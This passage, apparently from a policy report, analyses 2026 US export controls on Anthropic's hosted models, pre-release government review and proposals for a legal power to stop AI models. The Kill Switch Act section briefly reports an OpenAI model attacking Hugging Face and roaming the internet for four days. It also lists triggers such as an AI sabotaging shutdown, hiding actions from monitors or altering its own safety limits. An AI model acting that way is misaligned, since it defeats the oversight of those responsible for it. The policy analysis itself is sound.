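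Anthropic could not have identified foreign nationals from location data, however accurate. Blocking every connection from outside the United States would have cut off Americans on holiday in Mexico while still serving French students in Boston. Each answer to one of those students might have been a violation. Companies can owe civil penalties for unintentional export violations, so Anthropic could not safely rely on a rough filter. The order also took effect immediately, which left no time to check the passports of a very large number of customers.

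R Street calls compliance "completely impossible". That was true on a Friday evening, but with several weeks' notice Anthropic could have asked its customers for identity documents, as banks do. The letter of 26 June avoided the problem by naming organisations and covering all their employees, whatever their nationality. This works for a short list of companies that defend networks, but not for a product sold to the general public. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a complete shutdown may also have suited Anthropic politically, but the threat of prosecution is enough to explain the shutdown.

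The order was also too narrow in one respect. If the models had stayed available to Americans, an American could still have asked them for something dangerous and forwarded the answer to a foreign intelligence service. R Street notes that nothing in the order addressed this.

### Weights, answers and access

The legal case depends first on what the government claims to control. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities: the model's weights, the dangerous content it can produce, and any access to the running model. The table shows how each claim would apply to the same events if a court accepted it.

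| Event | Control on weights | Control on dangerous answers | Control on all access, as in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Canadian employee of Anthropic works with the weights in San Francisco | Licence needed | No licence needed for the weights | Licence needed |
| A customer in Toronto has the model summarise a lease | No licence needed | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| A customer in Toronto obtains working attack code | No licence needed | Licence arguably needed | Licence needed |
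| An American in Ohio obtains attack code | No licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| The American emails the code abroad | No licence needed | The American may need one | Not addressed |

Weights are the easiest part of a model to bring under export law because a file of weights is an item that someone can send, copy or steal. Rozenshtein calls it "the actual technology item itself". The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that giving a foreign person access to the weights is probably a release of technology. But ordinary customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on them could not have justified cutting off public access.

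The government has a respectable argument that export controls cover individual answers from AI models. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* says export law clearly covers such answers. It describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers plain questions about weapons and other defence items. Every model produced information in at least one category that an expert thought export law would probably control. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct. The article argues that the developer is legally the exporter, even when a user has tricked the model.

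This argument supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. A government worried about attack code can require a developer to withhold it. Rozenshtein writes that to ban foreigners from using the model to summarise leases as well, the government would have to show that the developer's filters don't work, which was in dispute. The Harvard essay adds that the letter imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves, without mentioning individual answers or naming the controlled items that those answers would help to develop. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

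### Whether using a model is a "release"

The government's case is weakest on hosted access. For users abroad, it has to show that Anthropic sends the model out of the country by answering a prompt. For foreigners in the United States, the government relies on the deemed-export rule, which applies to a "release" of technology or source code.

BIS explained in 2016 that technology is released only when it is revealed. Seeing an item briefly does not necessarily reveal the technology in it, and potential access alone is not enough. A Fable 5 user sends text and gets text back, without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology.

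BIS had also published three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies understood to mean that remote use of software is not an export. They were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The Remote Access Security Act is further evidence against the government, since Congress would hardly need to give BIS a power it already had. The November rule on rented chips does not cover this case, because it controls chips physically shipped to data centres abroad. Fable 5 ran on servers that the company used to provide a service, and no comparable item left the country.

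The government could argue that if foreign developers can copy some of a model's capability from its answers, access to the model may indirectly give them the technology. Anthropic has warned about this practice, called distillation. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code, from which a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, so a foreign engineer in California may receive a complete working program without a deemed export taking place, even though he could reverse-engineer it. It is hard to see why a model's answers should be controlled more strictly when he cannot even copy the model.

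That comparison helps Anthropic only with foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad can still be an export. For users abroad, the company would have to rely mainly on the advisory opinions and on the fact that the model stays where it is.

### The powers cited in the letter

Lutnick issued his order as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a single company. The government's case is strong on this procedural point, since the department had used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security notes in a separate analysis of the order. But the power only covers exports and transfers of items that are already subject to the regulations, so a letter cannot make answering a prompt an export if it isn't one already.

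The letter cited section 744.22 of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence if an item poses an unacceptable risk of diversion to a "military-intelligence" use or user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, confirms that officials feared such diversion. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive skills give that fear a factual basis.

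But the section concerns particular countries, while the order covered the whole world and so treated a Canadian lawyer the same as a Russian intelligence officer. The government's best reply would probably be that Russian officers can pretend to be Canadian lawyers, and that Anthropic could not tell them apart. That might justify strict identity checks for foreign customers, but it is a weaker reason to require a licence for Anthropic's own foreign researchers, whose identities the company knows. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

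The second authority was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the regulations. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A frontier model fits that description better than it fits a section on military intelligence in a few countries. However, on 18 June members of Congress asked the department whether it had first completed the interagency consultation and public notice that the law requires for identifying an emerging technology. They also asked on what basis it claimed authority if it had not (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). If the department skipped those steps, a court could reject this ground without deciding what a release is.

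According to the Harvard essay, sanctions law is an even shakier basis for controlling AI models than export law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict many dealings with foreigners, and US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the act bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers, and the Treasury office that runs the sanctions has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

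### The exception for published software

Section 734.7 of the regulations exempts published software. The Harvard essay presents this as a plausible defence for Anthropic, because Fable 5 had been publicly available worldwide. The exemption, like the protection of informational materials in sanctions law, reflects the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

The defence has an obvious weakness because Anthropic had offered a service without publishing the software behind it. Nobody could download Fable 5, and only selected partners could use Mythos 5. The exemption fits an open-weight model much better. Individual answers do not clearly qualify either, since Just Security argues that a reply written for one user is not a publication, even if anyone can use the model.

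The government would still have trouble attacking this defence while maintaining that each use of Fable 5 released the model to the user. On that theory, Anthropic had released the model to anyone in the world who opened an account, which looks a lot like publication. If using the model did not release it, neither the exemption nor the deemed-export rule is relevant.

### The earlier control on weights

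The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the only earlier US export rule aimed at AI models. It added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It did not apply to published weights, which a licensing rule could no longer contain. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay describe the rule as rescinded, but it was not formally repealed until November 2026.

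In June 2026 the government therefore had a public rule about model weights that it had chosen not to enforce. Enforcing the rule would have given all developers the same threshold, and it would not have cut off Fable 5's customers, because the rule did not cover hosted access. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider 2026), the former official Chris McGuire says that the Biden administration generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule, out of concern for the effect on business in the United States. Lutnick's order had the effect that those exemptions were meant to prevent.

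As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, to publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Every developer would know in advance which models might need a licence.

### The encryption precedent

US governments have tried before to keep powerful software from foreigners. Until late 1996, the government classified strong encryption as a munition under export law, and American companies often sold foreign customers versions with shorter, weaker keys. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued.

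In 1996 Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal judge in San Francisco, held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. She then struck down the licensing scheme for encryption exports as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. When the Clinton administration moved encryption to the Commerce Department's regulations, she reached the same conclusion about those. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed two to one. It objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and included no firm deadlines or court review.

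The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. But the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place, so the case produced no binding appeal ruling.

The panel's objections would apply at least as strongly to the June order, which had no published criteria and no time limit. A challenger would have more difficulty than Bernstein in showing that protected speech was at stake, because Bernstein wanted other people to read his code, while Anthropic keeps its code and weights secret. Its customers receive machine-generated text, and legal scholars disagree about whether that is protected speech. Users could perhaps claim a right to receive the information, but that is a different argument from Bernstein's.

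Encryption was also harder to control in practice than a hosted AI model. Anyone can copy source code once it is on the internet, but a company can withhold a hosted model at any time because every answer comes from its own servers. Both controls are much less useful, however, when foreigners can get something similar elsewhere. Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, points out that the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai released strong models around the time of the shutdown, and that anyone could download Z.ai's weights. Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which used an earlier Mythos model to find bugs in its Firefox browser, so he had an interest in access. He concedes that the Chinese releases do not prove that Chinese models match Mythos.

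### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. It called the affair a misunderstanding, negotiated, and later thanked the administration for working to resolve it. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, did challenge the order. Some of Legion's developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the order would have affected them even if Anthropic had been able to tell which users the order covered.

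Legion sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers and asking the judge to set it aside. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that the company also planned to seek a preliminary order to stop enforcement during the case. Legion said it had lost its most important development tool overnight and could not regain the ground it was losing to competitors. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared that the government could treat other developers, such as OpenAI, the same way.

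The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped its claims (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). So the court never decided whether access to a hosted model is an export.

The same thing could easily happen again. A developer that is losing revenue every day has a strong reason to negotiate instead of suing, and the government can end a lawsuit by lifting the order once it has what it wants. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed in June to security commitments, including earlier government access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Anthropic had already been cooperating on testing for nearly two years, so it might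 have made some of these commitments anyway.

### Speed, bluntness and later use

The order stopped use of the model quickly. Amazon raised the alarm on a Thursday, and by the end of Friday nobody could use Fable 5. No legislature or ordinary product regulator acts that fast, and if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks said, even a few days' delay might have mattered. Restoring access took much longer because the letter did not specify what Anthropic had to fix.

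The order also made no exception for allies or for the defenders in Project Glasswing. McGuire called it "insane" that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes let China get the chips used to make them. More than 80 security leaders protested that the shutdown deprived defenders of useful tools without removing the danger. Defenders did lose useful tools, but they could still use Anthropic's earlier models, which the order did not cover.

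The lack of a published standard is harder to excuse than the bluntness. Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed ten days before the letter, ruled out mandatory licensing, and developers could not know how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would step in. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable cyber skills, and it was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Critics therefore suspected retaliation. Rasser thinks an objective observer could suspect personal animosity, but argues that the government needed a proper process even if its technical case was sound.

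Anthropic, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has since proposed a way to score jailbreaks. The score would depend on how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still require, and how easily other people could find the method. Anthropic says Amazon's discovery would have scored very low on the first criterion. The companies that drafted the scale also sell the models it would apply to, so the government would need its own testers to use it.

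In October 2026, an interviewer asked Emil Michael whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and he said they were. Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, where he is responsible for relations with AI developers. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he cited the old limits on encryption as a precedent and named enforcement by the Justice Department as another option. He said Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model, and promised that the administration would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

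The encryption controls are an awkward precedent for Michael, because judges repeatedly ruled against them before the government dropped most of them. His statement could also hurt the government in a future case, because section 744.22 is about the risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain an item, and a company can be uncooperative without creating that risk.

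## Government access before release and proposals for a power to block

The June order cut off Fable 5 three days after its release, when customers were already relying on it. If officials examine a model before release, they can object while a delay would still do little harm. Trump had ordered a procedure for this in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, but he gave officials 60 days to work out the details, so it was not ready when Fable 5 was released.

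### The procedure in Executive Order 14409

Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled, a new model goes through five steps, all of them optional for the developer:

1. While the model is still under development, the developer asks the government whether it counts as a covered frontier model.
2. The director of the NSA decides, using a classified benchmark of cyber capability. The director first consults other officials, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks.
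3. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", organisations that will get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model to those partners, and to the public when it chooses.

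Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though press accounts often describe them as the last month before public release. No rule limits how long the partners can have the model before everyone else, so a developer that follows every step could wait much longer than a month to release it publicly.

The early access is supposed to help defenders. Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute fixes. He told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, doubted that access alone would help a hospital with a tight budget and a tiny security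 team.

The government cannot refuse a release at any step. Section 3(c) rules out reading the section "to authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This limits only what officials can do under that section. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies have under other laws, so the Commerce Department could demand an export licence ten days later without violating Section 3(c). Under Section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue the government for violating Section 3(c).

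The order's benchmark measures only cyber capability, so the order would not cover a model that could help make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. Joe O'Brien points out that developers use their most capable models internally long before release and may never release some of them. His colleague Theo Bearman notes that outside testers have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time developers give them. The Congressional Research Service says that the scheme fails if major developers decline to take part, and that a government collection of sensitive model details would attract attackers. The order provided no new money.

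### The unpublished framework of August 2026

Officials went through the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies at the White House on 4 August. The administration decided not to publish it, and declined to comment when Axios reported the decision in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The framework was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders know about it from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

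According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. That may be broader than the order's cyber test, but neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. Several officials from different agencies conduct the review. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have only limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes these to be the developer's own employees.

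Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Testers then see something close to what customers will get, but the developer may already have been using the model internally for months. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July involved an unreleased model, and a review just before launch would have come too late to prevent it. The limits on employees would reduce this risk only during the review.

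The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released. Restricting a model after its weights are published would achieve little, so a review before release would be more valuable for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because it is the last chance to change anything. A voluntary American scheme would probably not attract the Chinese developers whose open-weight releases most worry the US government, but it could have included American developers.

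### CAISI's testing agreements

The government also tests models through CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), first made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. These early agreements did not provide for publishing the test results. By July 2026 CAISI also had pre-release testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had carried out more than 40 evaluations, according to Rasser.

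CAISI is small for this task. Rasser puts it at roughly 30 staff and about $30 million in total funding since 2024, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. It can't restrict a model, whatever it finds. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that CAISI has no confirmed director. Under the order, the lead agencies consult NIST among other bodies, but the NSA director decides.

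OpenAI proposed a larger role for CAISI in June. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend safeguards, but could not "approve or block deployments". Dean Ball thought this reasonable. He argued that Trump's classified process could easily become a licensing authority, and that a civilian agency that tests mostly in the open is less likely to do so.

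### Whether voluntary review amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps have together already created such a system, although no single step did. He points to the voluntary review, the export order against Anthropic ten days later and the limited launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 two weeks after that. OpenAI said officials had asked for the limits, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called them "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

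Conner concludes that the president now decides, without clear authority from Congress, which standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. Conner gives hypothetical examples of an administration that gives new models to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to its Democratic counterpart, or that holds back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family has invested. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

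The GPT-5.6 launch is good evidence for his argument because a company changed its plans at the government's request and waited for permission. But it is a single case that predates the finished framework, and outsiders cannot easily tell how officials have handled later models. The order against Anthropic also followed a reported jailbreak, so it did not show that a company would be punished merely for skipping a review.

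A company that sells a medicine without a licence breaks the law, but a developer that releases a model without a review does not. The government would need another legal basis to stop the release, and export law may not provide one for a hosted model. This legal difference matters most to a developer that can afford to lose revenue during a lawsuit. One that can't has almost as much reason to comply as it would under a licensing law.

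The administration says the framework is voluntary. *License to Model* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports this position but calls the review "not-so 'voluntary'" in a heading. The text of the order supports the administration's claim. But Emil Michael has endorsed export controls as a means of discipline, and a company that expects such treatment has little choice about cooperating.

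Only a handful of companies saw the framework, and the others do not know whether it could apply to them. According to Nolan, smaller and open-source laboratories fear that customers will come to prefer closed models with a kind of government approval. An open-weight developer might then be worse off outside the scheme, even though it has fewer obligations there. Others think the exclusion helps companies that are trying to catch up. Nolan's article includes no government reply to these concerns, and nobody has yet shown that customers behave this way.

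The scheme's secrecy also drew criticism from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, wrote that a rulebook known only to tech companies "doesn't work". Thierer of the R Street Institute, who criticizes government control, called the scheme a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests that the government could publish the computing power or type of automated cyber capability that triggers a review without revealing its tests. Export rules have long used public thresholds, such as key length for encryption and performance for computers, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. If the government published its triggers, developers would know whether they faced a review, and officials would find it harder to justify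 singling out one company.

### The September accord and the new task forces

On 29 September, Trump signed a two-page document with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump ordered federal agencies that day to adopt for AI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* gives the title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both articles describe the same signatories and promises, so these are almost certainly two names for one document.

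Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that prevent them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed

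The company chooses its auditor, and the reports go to its own board. None of the four layers gives a government agency the results or lets it delay a model. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update standards and wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Trump called the document "morally binding", but Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* points out that it has no legal force of its own. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the Federal Trade Commission could still punish a company that breaks its public promises. Cato likes this arrangement because companies stay free to choose their auditors and adapt their methods. Cato's main criticism is that the document does not settle when, why and with which tools the government may intervene.

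On 4 October Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force that coordinates federal AI policy. Its other members include Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. Trump's social media announcement gave it no new power over companies.

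The Justice Department formed its own task force in a memorandum dated 13 October and published on 5 November. According to National Law Review, the task force coordinates criminal and civil cases that involve AI, recommends priorities, drafts guidance for prosecutors and serves as the department's contact with the Force. At its request, prosecutors should notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle, but they do not appear to need its approval.

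Only the executive order and the Justice Department memorandum are binding, and they apply only to officials. A developer that declines a review, ignores the accord or refuses to meet Clayton breaks no law. The government's leverage over companies comes from older laws on exports, computer crime and deception, and the Justice Department's task force may make their enforcement better organised.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

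Several proposals in Congress and from think tanks would replace this leverage with a written power to stop a model. One House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In an announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), they presented it as a way to stop systems that can cause catastrophic harm.

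The bill would apply to a system only if developing it took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, its operator sells access to it, and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The operator would have to be able to stop new requests, cut off users, reduce the system's computing power, disable a single capability or shut everything down.

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes when the government could order this. The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had taken place. Examples include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its weights. Unintended conduct by an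 AI system that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also count.

The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might start by limiting access or disabling one capability. The company would carry out the order itself, because the bill gives the government no direct access to the company's servers. The company would also have to preserve the weights and records as evidence. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

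The technical requirement adds little for hosted models, as Anthropic's quick shutdown in June showed. The bill would mainly add the legal authority, a list of triggers and options milder than a shutdown. A developer that publishes weights but sells no access seems to fall outside the bill.

The bill might also not have covered the incident that inspired it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing and that the bill covers systems offered to customers, while the Hugging Face attack began during an internal test of an unreleased model. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, but OpenAI's models had roamed the internet for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), an opinion piece on Lieu's website.

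The Kill Switch Act also would not fit the Fable 5 case well, because its listed triggers concern systems that escape their developer's control. In a jailbreak, the user causes the problem and the model does what the user asks. The bill is therefore mainly a safety measure that would let the government stop a malfunctioning system, and it would do little to determine who may hold a capable one.

Thierer mainly objects that the power is more likely to be misused than to stop an emergency. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that officials would be "very unlikely" to be able to use it immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to treat the government's requirements as a "false baseline of safety" and stop competing to do better. His point about speed is convincing for an attack that is over within days, but less so for a system that keeps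 causing damage while its developer hesitates. His prediction about companies is a guess. Frazier objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what exactly would be shut off and when that is justified.

### Rasser's security review agency

Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, proposes a permanent agency that would already be familiar with a model when an emergency arises. Congress would build the agency on CAISI, give it independent leadership and protected funding, and separately create a narrow legal power to act on its findings. He insists on both the agency and the power. If the government had only testers, it would have to rely on ill-suited laws such as export controls. The testers are needed because orders would otherwise be based on unproven claims.

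The agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release and publish written findings, with outside experts checking the results. If someone reported an acute threat after release, the agency would have 72 hours to decide whether the claim was credible and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless an independent check and a written decision followed within 30 days. Rasser thinks 72 hours is enough because the agency would only be checking one claim against results it already had.

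The remedy would depend on the finding:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A repair and monitoring |
| Moderate help for people who misuse the model | Release under conditions, with narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk capability whose safeguards users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required repairs |
| An acute threat to national security | Emergency order, classified review and involvement of other agencies |

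The June jailbreak belonged in the first row by Anthropic's account and in the third or fourth by the government's. An independent test could have settled which account was right. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) favours a similar approach for small faults. The government would tell the company about a jailbreak in confidence and give it a fixed time to fix the fault, as security researchers already do with ordinary software. The company would also get written notice, a chance to respond and a right of appeal.

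The main objection to Rasser's agency is that companies would capture it or presidents would politicise it. Rasser replies that the present system is worse in both respects, since in June a private warning from one chief executive to a cabinet member led to a shutdown with no public record. His safeguards include staggered terms for the agency's leaders, conflict-of-interest rules, several competing outside evaluators and funding from taxes instead of industry fees. These safeguards would make interference more visible, but they would require large changes, because CAISI currently depends on the commerce secretary.

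A second objection is that the review would delay releases. Rasser answers that it would mostly happen alongside tests developers already run, and that companies can plan for a scheduled review better than for a sudden shutdown. He cites estimates of $84 million to $100 million a year for a properly equipped CAISI, which is cheap by the standards of national security.

### Other proposals for a gate

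Third Way's *Check Before Launch* would have CAISI decide whether a model is safe to release. A government agency can work with classified information and would work well with BIS, which is in the same department. Under the Atlantic Council's plan, CAISI and BIS would have separate roles, and BIS could restrict a model only after a written finding by CAISI. The Atlantic Council also warns that under either plan, companies that now share information with CAISI voluntarily may stop if what they disclose can lead to a restriction. It therefore recommends thresholds for review that do not depend on what companies volunteer.

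In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body funded by AI companies and supported by the government, modelled on the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, any model, open or closed and from any country, would have to pass them to be deployed in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the plan, while Amodei preferred a federal agency with power to block releases. Hassabis did not explain how the body would compel Chinese developers to submit their models. Most of its board would be independent, but the companies whose models it tests would still fund it.

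The voluntary procedure and the June order are included below for comparison:

| Arrangement | Who can trigger a stop | On what evidence | For how long | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody, though a developer may agree to wait | Classified cyber benchmark | Up to 30 days of government access before trusted partners get the model | None, since there is no order to challenge |
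| Export order, as in June 2026 | The Commerce Department | No published standard | Until the department lifts it | Constitutional claims, but little ordinary court review |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary, after consulting two other officials | A finding that a covered incident has occurred | In proportion to the nature and urgency of the incident | A request to the homeland security secretary |
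| Rasser's agency | The new agency | A credible acute threat, then independent validation | Lapses without a written decision within 30 days | Courts |
| Conner's outline, for the Center for American Progress | The executive branch | No standard proposed, but mandatory disclosure | Temporarily | Courts, and possibly Congress |

Conner's outline is the least detailed, but it would apply to any restriction on a model, whichever law the government used. Under the others, if Congress created a careful new procedure but left the export laws as they are, an administration in a hurry could still send a letter like the one in June.

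### Prospects after the midterm elections

The Democrats won the midterm elections of November 2026. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, gives them at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. If every Democrat voted for an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Trump wants the companies to police themselves and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

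Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about AI risk and wants development to slow down, thinks 60 votes are probably achievable but that overriding a veto of strong rules would be very hard. He sees signs that kill switches, incident reporting and whistleblower protection might attract much larger majorities. He also recommends attaching provisions to bills that a president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence act, and names proper funding for CAISI as the most obvious candidate. Another incident as alarming as the Hugging Face attack might change more votes than the election did.

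Lieu gained influence on 18 November, when House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, the fourth-ranking post in their leadership. He wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the outgoing Congress ends, but in late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Senator Maria Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and a likely choice to chair it. In October she published a plan under which independent auditors would verify a developer's safeguards before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

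The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is the best-known rival to the Kill Switch Act. It concentrates on transparency, audits and incident reports, and contains no similar power to stop a model. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in those areas. Trahan has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws, and Lieu says he would reject any bill that treats federal standards as a maximum. This dispute could delay the whole package, since many companies want a federal law mainly to avoid fifty different state laws.

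Democrats also have to consider that Trump's homeland security secretary would be the first to use the power created by the Kill Switch Act. Many of them share Conner's fear that this administration would use control over AI against its critics. They therefore have reason to prefer an independent agency and strong court review, the features Trump is least likely to sign into law.

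## Compelling developers to serve the state

A government may want to use a model on terms the developer refuses, and a power to block releases does not help it do that. Developers attach conditions when they sell frontier models or access to them. A US agency that dislikes the conditions can negotiate the contract, exclude the developer from federal business, or try to force it to supply the model under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president give government orders priority and direct private production for national defence.

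In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, negotiated with Anthropic, threatened it with the Defense Production Act (DPA), and then excluded it. The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

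### The two uses Anthropic refused

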